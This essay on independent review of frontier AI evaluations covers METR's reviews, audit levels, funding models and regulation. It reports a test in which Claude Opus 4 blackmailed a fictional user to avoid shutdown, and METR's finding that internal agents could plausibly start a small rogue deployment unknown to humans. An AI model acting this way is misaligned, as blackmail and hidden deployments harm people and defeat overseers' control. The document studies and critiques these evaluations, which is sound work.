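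For the March and May reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It did not use this right, and a veto would have been hard to hide because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way. A reviewer who knows the company can block a review may still soften the criticism. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

A voluntary review may also never happen. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, states that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

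### METR's own tests at four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR ran its own evaluations instead of only assessing AI companies' arguments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also provided private information about how they used and monitored AI.

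METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

METR also had more control over publication than it had in the reviews. The companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

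The companies still had considerable influence. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so a reader cannot rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

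METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and a reviewer should omit claims it cannot defend. But METR's admission shows that a reviewer can feel pressure even when the company has no control over the text, because the reviewer will need access again.

### Levels of access

"Access" can mean very different things, so Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it and time to study it. They then define three levels:

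| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant increase in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A very large increase in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

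Charnock and colleagues intend these levels to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms.

More access mainly reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability. For example, an evaluator who has a version of the model that does not refuse can tell refusal from inability. More time lets evaluators fix faulty tests and rerun them, which also reduces false alarms.

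More access also increases the risk of leaks. Evaluators with grey-box access could work out details of a model's design, and those who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Some newer tools for protecting private data are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

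### Three proposed standards

#### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. These describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They differ from the access levels, despite the similar name, because access is only one of the things that determine that confidence.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors do | Rough cost |
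|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test one system and rely heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Reproduce some of the company's tests, interview staff and compare policies with practice | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Monitor continuously, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
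| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify claims well enough to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

METR's reviews don't exactly match any one level. The October review resembles AAL-2 in that it took about two months and used unredacted documents. But AAL-2 auditors also reproduce a sample of the company's tests and interview staff from several departments, whereas METR interviewed one person.

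Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit may correctly find that a company's best-known model is safe and still miss a riskier internal one. METR took a similar approach in its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed companies' internal use of AI instead of a particular release.

#### Conditions for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after leaders of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

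1. Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and payment does not depend on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and allows them to report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact sensitive details only through a process with a time limit.
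4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can rely on continued funding if they reach them.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except for the data of customers and other outsiders.

Only the second condition addresses independence of judgement, and it does so partially. Several organisations that use the same tests or rely on the same company documents can still make the same mistake. The condition would be stronger if they worked separately before comparing results.

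#### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum describes three purposes for outside assessment: confirming the developer's work, testing whether its conclusions hold under different methods (which the forum calls robustness), and adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks (which it calls supplementation). Outside work that fills a gap in the developer's own testing is useful, but someone else still has to review it.

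The three proposals differ most on access and on who counts as independent:

| | Brundage and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as independent | Third parties only | Organisations that AI companies do not own or govern | Mainly third parties, but some internal teams can also do open-ended assessments |
| Access | Increases with the level of assurance | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Only the minimum information necessary |
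| Publication | Public report, with a fuller version for the board | Evaluator controls the text, apart from limited redactions | No rule about who controls the text |
| Payment | Never depends on results, and at AAL-3 comes from someone other than the company | Never depends on findings | Calls for sustainable funding without choosing a model |

These differences partly reflect who wrote the proposals. Developers would be harmed if a reviewer leaked their secrets. Several signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter lead organisations that could do the embedded work, and three METR employees co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

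The "minimum necessary" rule is sensible when a reviewer has one narrow question, such as whether a score follows from the logs. It works less well for a judgement about overall risk, because the developer may not know which information matters. In October 2025, Anthropic did not realise that its first answer about training pressure was doubtful until METR asked for more. Access close to an employee's is the better standard for such reviews, as long as the company can control the release of sensitive material.

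### Who should pay

If the company being assessed pays for the review, the arrangement is simple and the business that creates the risk bears the cost. Taxpayers do not have to subsidise a profitable industry, and the company can start a review as soon as it has a model to test.

Reviewers who want more work may avoid upsetting the client. Making payment independent of the result helps, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, a reviewer may still expect to lose the next contract if their findings are harsh. They call for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. In the meantime, reviewers could limit the share of their income that comes from any one client. Other professions often use a threshold of 10% or 15%, but this would be hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers.

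Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled fund to which each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They used spending figures of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, which would make each contribution about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would move to a different company after a set period. By the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, even $10 million could pay for several audits at AAL-2.

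The main advantage is that a company could no longer choose a lenient reviewer or drop a strict one. However, the money would still come from the industry, so the companies must not control the fund's board. This is a practical concern because Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together. A levy on capital spending would also undercharge developers that rent computers instead of buying them.

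The evidence for changing who pays for reviews comes mostly from other industries. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, an energy company that collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud. Andersen also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, so the case is a strong argument for the AI Evaluator Forum's ban on other significant business, which would apply whoever paid for the review. The case is weaker evidence that audit fees alone corrupt auditors, although Koivula and Tlaie also cite research in which financial incentives biased auditors towards management.

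Public funding removes the commercial tie, but reviewers may then depend on a government's budget and priorities. Governments may also struggle to hire enough experts. Donations have filled part of the funding gap, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable to support a larger field.

A pooled fund that chooses the reviewers seems the best of these options for routine reviews of the largest developers, with public bodies handling work that requires classified knowledge. But neither source of money guarantees access. UK AISI did not need Anthropic's money and still had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR was concerned about its relationships with the companies because it needed their cooperation. Companies that pay into a fund would therefore also have to agree in advance on what its reviewers may see and for how long, and on what they may publish.

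## Whether reproducible evaluations improve governance

Even a fully independent review improves governance only if it changes what someone decides. Supporters of reproducible evaluations could argue that it will, as follows:

1. Companies and regulators base important decisions about AI models, such as whether to release one, on evaluation results.
2. Outsiders cannot tell a real finding from an artefact (a result that comes from the test rather than the model) unless someone without a stake in the result has checked it.
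3. Independent review catches enough artefacts to justify its cost and the delay it causes.

They conclude that decisions should rest only on reviewed results.

Some of the argument's appeal comes from comparisons with other industries. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on their own trial results. These comparisons show that independent checking is normal, but not how much difference it makes, which researchers in medicine and machine learning have measured.

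### Do companies act on outside evaluations?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The team classified 211 of them as evidence of a possible safety hazard in a particular model or company, based on the developers' own safety frameworks.

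The team then looked for public responses to 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk and found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of them (86%). A response counted only if the company publicly described a measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

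These figures may understate how often companies act, because a company that fixed a weakness without saying so counts as not having responded. But to have acted on even half of the 179 findings, companies would have had to quietly address 65 of the 154 that have no recorded response.

Companies may also have had good reasons to ignore some findings, such as those that were artefacts. The headline figures do not separate findings that a second evaluator confirmed from those that nobody checked, so they cannot show whether reproducibility makes companies more likely to respond. Comparing the two groups would help, although 179 findings would allow only a rough answer. If half of them were confirmed and about 14% of all findings received a response, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so a real difference of less than ten points could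 easily go undetected.

Release decisions may depend more on companies' own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and found that 68% were internal. Developers may not expect anyone to repeat these tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy at the time 50% for third-party replication, because Anthropic promised to publish key materials but did not require outside replication of the results.

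Evaluations inform decisions, but there is little public evidence that outsiders' findings change those decisions. More reliable findings will not help much if nobody has to respond to them. The Belfer Center therefore recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and following up, modelled on those in fields such as food, drugs and transport.

### Can outsiders judge an unchecked result?

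Brundage and colleagues believe that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, and a dispute from 2025 supports their view. Anthropic researchers gave each AI model access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his plans. The result made headlines and came up in Congress.

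According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most coverage failed to emphasise that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. When a model chose a harmless option, such as emailing the chief executive, they changed the scenario to rule it out. UK AISI then criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, took this as proof that the method was flawed.

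People who read only the headlines could not have known how much of the result came from the scenario. But re-running the test would not have settled the dispute, which was mainly about what the threat meant rather than whether the model had written it. A control condition, such as the same scenario with the harmless options left open, would have been more informative.

The researchers themselves also provided the details of how they built the scenario. Outsiders need more than a headline, but a developer can meet part of that need by publishing full records, without an independent reviewer.

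### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has the best evidence on what a second opinion changes, because many trials keep judgements from both the treating staff and a central committee. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) combined 47 such trials, all involving outcomes that require some judgement, with 275,078 patients in total.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event, such as a heart attack, with and without the treatment. For each trial, the review divided the odds ratio from the on-site assessments by the one from the committee's assessments. A result below 1 means the new treatment looked better in the on-site assessments than in the committee's.

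| On-site assessors | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| Did not know which treatment the patient received | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Knew the treatment, and the committee judged events identified independently of them | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Knew the treatment, and the committee judged events that they had identified | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

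On average, the committees made no difference to the estimated effect of treatment. The results differed between the three subgroups (*p* = 0.03), but every confidence interval includes 1 and one subgroup has only two trials. Cochrane cautiously concludes that committees may matter most when on-site assessors know which treatment patients received and the risk of misclassification is high.

Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, also found that none of the re-analysed stroke trials would have reached a different result without its adjudication committee. In nine trials with available costs, the committees cost an average of £2,295 for each outcome they corrected.

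Committees change so little because a trial compares two groups, and random errors affect both. In one simulated trial of 5,000 patients, on-site assessors would have had to misclassify about 65% of events at random to change the result. When the errors favoured one treatment, misclassifying about 2% to 6% of patients was enough.

Assessors disagreed more in a more recent stroke trial. According to *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (2025), local and central assessors gave different disability scores in 25.8% of cases. None of the three treatments had a clear effect under either set of scores, but one drug's odds ratio moved from 0.73 (interval up to 1.00) to 0.84 (interval up to 1.14). A committee can therefore affect a borderline result even if it usually makes little difference.

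#### How far this carries over

The trials probably understate the value of reviewing AI evaluations. A developer knows which model is its own, so it is more like an assessor who knows the treatment. Errors can also be much more common in AI evaluations than in the trials. In the stroke trials, on-site assessors and committees agreed on about 90% of strokes, whereas Kirgis and colleagues considered half of the airline tasks faulty.

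Many AI decisions also depend on whether a score reaches a threshold, rather than on how agents compare. Suppose agents A and B really solve 60% and 50% of the tasks, and the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct answers from each. Their scores fall to 54% and 45%, so A's score is still 1.2 times B's. But if a company restricts any agent that scores at least 55%, the grader's errors would leave A unrestricted.

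However, the trials suggest that correcting occasional random slips brings little benefit for the effort when the aim is to rank models that took the same test. A reviewer should spend the time looking for errors that favour one model. Publishing both sets of scores would also help. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* looked at cancer trials in which people knew who received which treatment, and found that only about half of the reports that claimed both local and central assessment gave both results.

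### Evidence from peer review

A panel that judges a whole safety argument is more like a conference committee than a committee that classifies strokes. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, which was larger.

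| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The analysis counts as agreement the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the 2021 figure for disagreement would be 26.6%.

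Even confident panels could be unreliable. In 24 cases in 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions although each was unanimous. Their concerns about ethics were even less consistent. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. This is worrying for safety reviews, where the most important cases are also rare.

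Most of the disagreements were about merit rather than errors. The conference normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. It rejected only four papers because of such a flaw, and in two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for strictness, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They also warned that consistent decisions can be wrong, since two committees that judged papers by counting their references would agree perfectly. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers, the two were correlated, so the reviewers seem to have been better at identifying weak papers than at ranking good ones.

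This evidence applies more to overall verdicts than to checks of records and scores. Whether a log contains a failed test is a question with a definite answer, unlike how important a paper is. The two teams that examined the airline tasks reached a kappa of 0.64, although kappas from such different tasks are only roughly comparable. A panel's verdict that a model is acceptably safe may therefore be much less reproducible than a finding that 12 of 200 grades are wrong, so decision-makers should ask for the detailed findings as well as the verdict.

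### When a review is worth its cost

Neither field gives a general answer about AI, but a simple rule shows what the answer depends on. Ignoring false alarms, a review is worthwhile if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *D*

Here *q* is the chance that the result contains an error big enough to change the decision, *s* is the chance that the review catches it, and *L* is the loss from deciding wrongly. *C* is the cost of the review and *D* is the loss from the delay.

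If *q* is 5% and *s* is 40%, one review in 50 prevents a bad decision. Checking UK AISI's 6,390 transcripts for one behaviour would cost about £2,100, and would pay for itself if a wrong decision cost more than £105,000. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would pay for itself only if a wrong decision cost more than $50 million plus 50 times the cost of any delay. These values of *q* and *s* are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate because the best-known reviews examined benchmarks that someone already suspected. Still, light checks are likely to pay for themselves in most important decisions, while full audits make sense only when a mistake would be very expensive.

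The conclusion that decisions should rest *only* on reviewed results is too strong. Suppose a new test suggests that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody has checked the result. If only reviewed results counted, the company could release the model as though the test had never happened. A safer rule would require a review before a reassuring result can support a release, but let an alarming result justify a pause while someone checks it. This rule would cause some unnecessary delays, which is a good reason to check alarming results first.

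### Review that lends credit without scrutiny

A review can make matters worse if it gives a weak result more authority. Regulators may relax and customers may stop asking questions, even though the reviewer looked at very little. A review that finds nothing also favours release by default if reviewers must prove that a model is dangerous and the developer does not have to prove that it is safe.

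The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) quotes three advocacy groups that say systems built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen industry leaders and weaken regulators.

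Recent arrangements give some grounds for this concern. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide its first embedded evaluators. NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), outside evaluators tested a Google DeepMind model, but the company's own experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports.

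A press release could describe an evaluation as "independently reviewed" whether the reviewer interviewed six employees or re-scored 300 random logs and found four errors, but these justify very different levels of confidence. The best response is to require reviewers to say exactly what they did. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a public statement after each evaluation that gives its boundaries, overall result and limitations. The statement would be even more useful if it included how many logs the reviewer re-scored and how many grades were wrong.

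Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related distinction in its title. An evaluator may have a desk at the company and a staff login without having checked any of the scores.

The objection is strongest when a review brings legal benefits. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a system of licensed independent verification organisations that check whether AI systems meet government safety standards. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that companies would volunteer in return for a trusted signal and "legal clarity". A company seeking these benefits will prefer the reviewer that is easiest to satisfy, so a government that offers legal benefits should also check the reviewers' work, for example by having a second organisation re-score some of it.

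### Details that are too dangerous to share

The official guidance on disclosure recognises that some evaluation details are unsafe to publish. If reproducibility meant that anyone could repeat a test, nobody should make the most important tests reproducible.

A result can be reproducible for a few trusted people without being reproducible for the public. Under the IVO proposal, the company and the body that oversees the reviewers would receive the full report and records, and the public would receive only a short statement. If an evaluation also involves a business that uses the model, the developer and the business would each get the findings relevant to them, without the other's confidential information. Error rates and counts of disagreements usually reveal nothing dangerous, so reviewers can publish them even when the transcripts have to stay secret.

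*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that detailed reports take more work than summaries and are more likely to expose weaknesses or trade secrets. It still recommends publishing detailed reports at least every three months, because they give readers more information to judge whether the proposed actions are adequate. It also calls for guarantees that developers cannot block publication. A right to withdraw might persuade more companies to take part, but it would let them suppress bad results.

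The drawback of restricted access is that the public has to trust a small group of reviewers, and nobody outside the group can catch the errors its members share. Having two organisations check the most sensitive results separately would reduce this problem without making anything public.

### Models that change every few weeks

A slow review may describe a model the company has already replaced. According to NPR, outside evaluators often receive only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, while a voluntary standard called AEF-1 says at least 20 business days are often necessary. If a company releases a model every six weeks, a four-week review before each release would take up two thirds of the cycle, and its competitors might go ahead with their own releases in the meantime.

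Reviewers can do much of their work between releases by examining the harness, the rubric and the grader. They can then re-score a random sample of logs from each new model, which may take only days. A longer review makes sense when a model is much more capable than the last one or when its score is close to a threshold. This approach depends on the company using the same harness each time, since a different harness can change the score greatly.

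Review can also continue after the release. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that governance should rely on ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests, and that existing US law on performance measurement, policymaking and procurement already provides a basis for it. Later review protects people only if someone can still restrict the model. A company cannot take back weights it has published for anyone to download, so the full review has to happen before they are published.

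Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that reviews are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". If he is right, more efficient methods will save reviewers time but still leave them with too little, and the law would have to set a minimum review period.

### Tests that developers train for

Developers can practise for a test that anyone can repeat. Once a score matters to regulators, companies have a reason to raise it by whatever means is easiest, and the result may be reproducible but a poor measure of performance in real use.

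Picking the highest-scoring of several model variants can inflate the reported score, even without special training. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of how developers and evaluators influence each other, mentions that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking based on users' votes. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied by chance as much as in the earlier ten-prompt example, the highest-scoring one would score about four points too high on average. Some of Meta's variants were presumably better than others, so the real inflation is unknown.

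The simulation lets richer developers pay for more submissions and lets the evaluator earn money from them. It illustrates how inflation could arise but does not measure how common it is, because the researchers chose the developers' budgets and used settings that maximize the effect.

Keeping test tasks secret helps prevent developers from training models on them, but makes the test harder for outsiders to check. The usual compromise is to let a few reviewers see the secret tasks and to publish old ones after retiring them. Regularly rebuilding the test with new tasks is a better safeguard. If a model scores 80% on the established test and 60% on new tasks of similar difficulty, the developer may have trained for the old test. Re-running a fixed test would not reveal this, so regulators should not reward re-runs alone but also ask for some rebuilt tests.

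### What the rules ask for

By December 2026, several governments had rules or agreements on independent checking, most of which called for an audit but not for reproducible results.

| | Status | Independent checking | Does it ask for reproducibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Yearly audit of compliance from January 2028 | No, an audit |
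| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | External auditor or evaluator | No, an assessment of safety practices |

The EU Code comes closest to what supporters of reproducibility want. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for rigorous evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The European Commission explains that the chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. However, these evaluators may run their own tests, so a company could comply without anyone repeating its evaluations.

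The Code also requires a company's report to the EU's AI Office to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can request more. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but not to check its scores. If 5% of the grades were wrong, five samples would have only a 23% chance of including an error, so the right to request more is important. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

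Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes these as audits of a developer's compliance with the act. The law also has rules on access for auditors and on keeping and publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Latham & Watkins notes that the audit requirement starts a year after the rest of the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, since similar laws in California and New York rely on what developers disclose. But an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without checking whether any of the scores were right.

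Two California bills dealt mainly with who does the checking. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) nationally.

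The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia made a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

Lawmakers could add a reproducibility check to audits at little extra cost. They could require the auditor to draw a random sample of logs from the evaluations a developer relies on, re-score them without seeing the original grades, and publish the number of errors. Without such a requirement, a developer that pays for its own audit has little reason to ask for one that might lower its scores.
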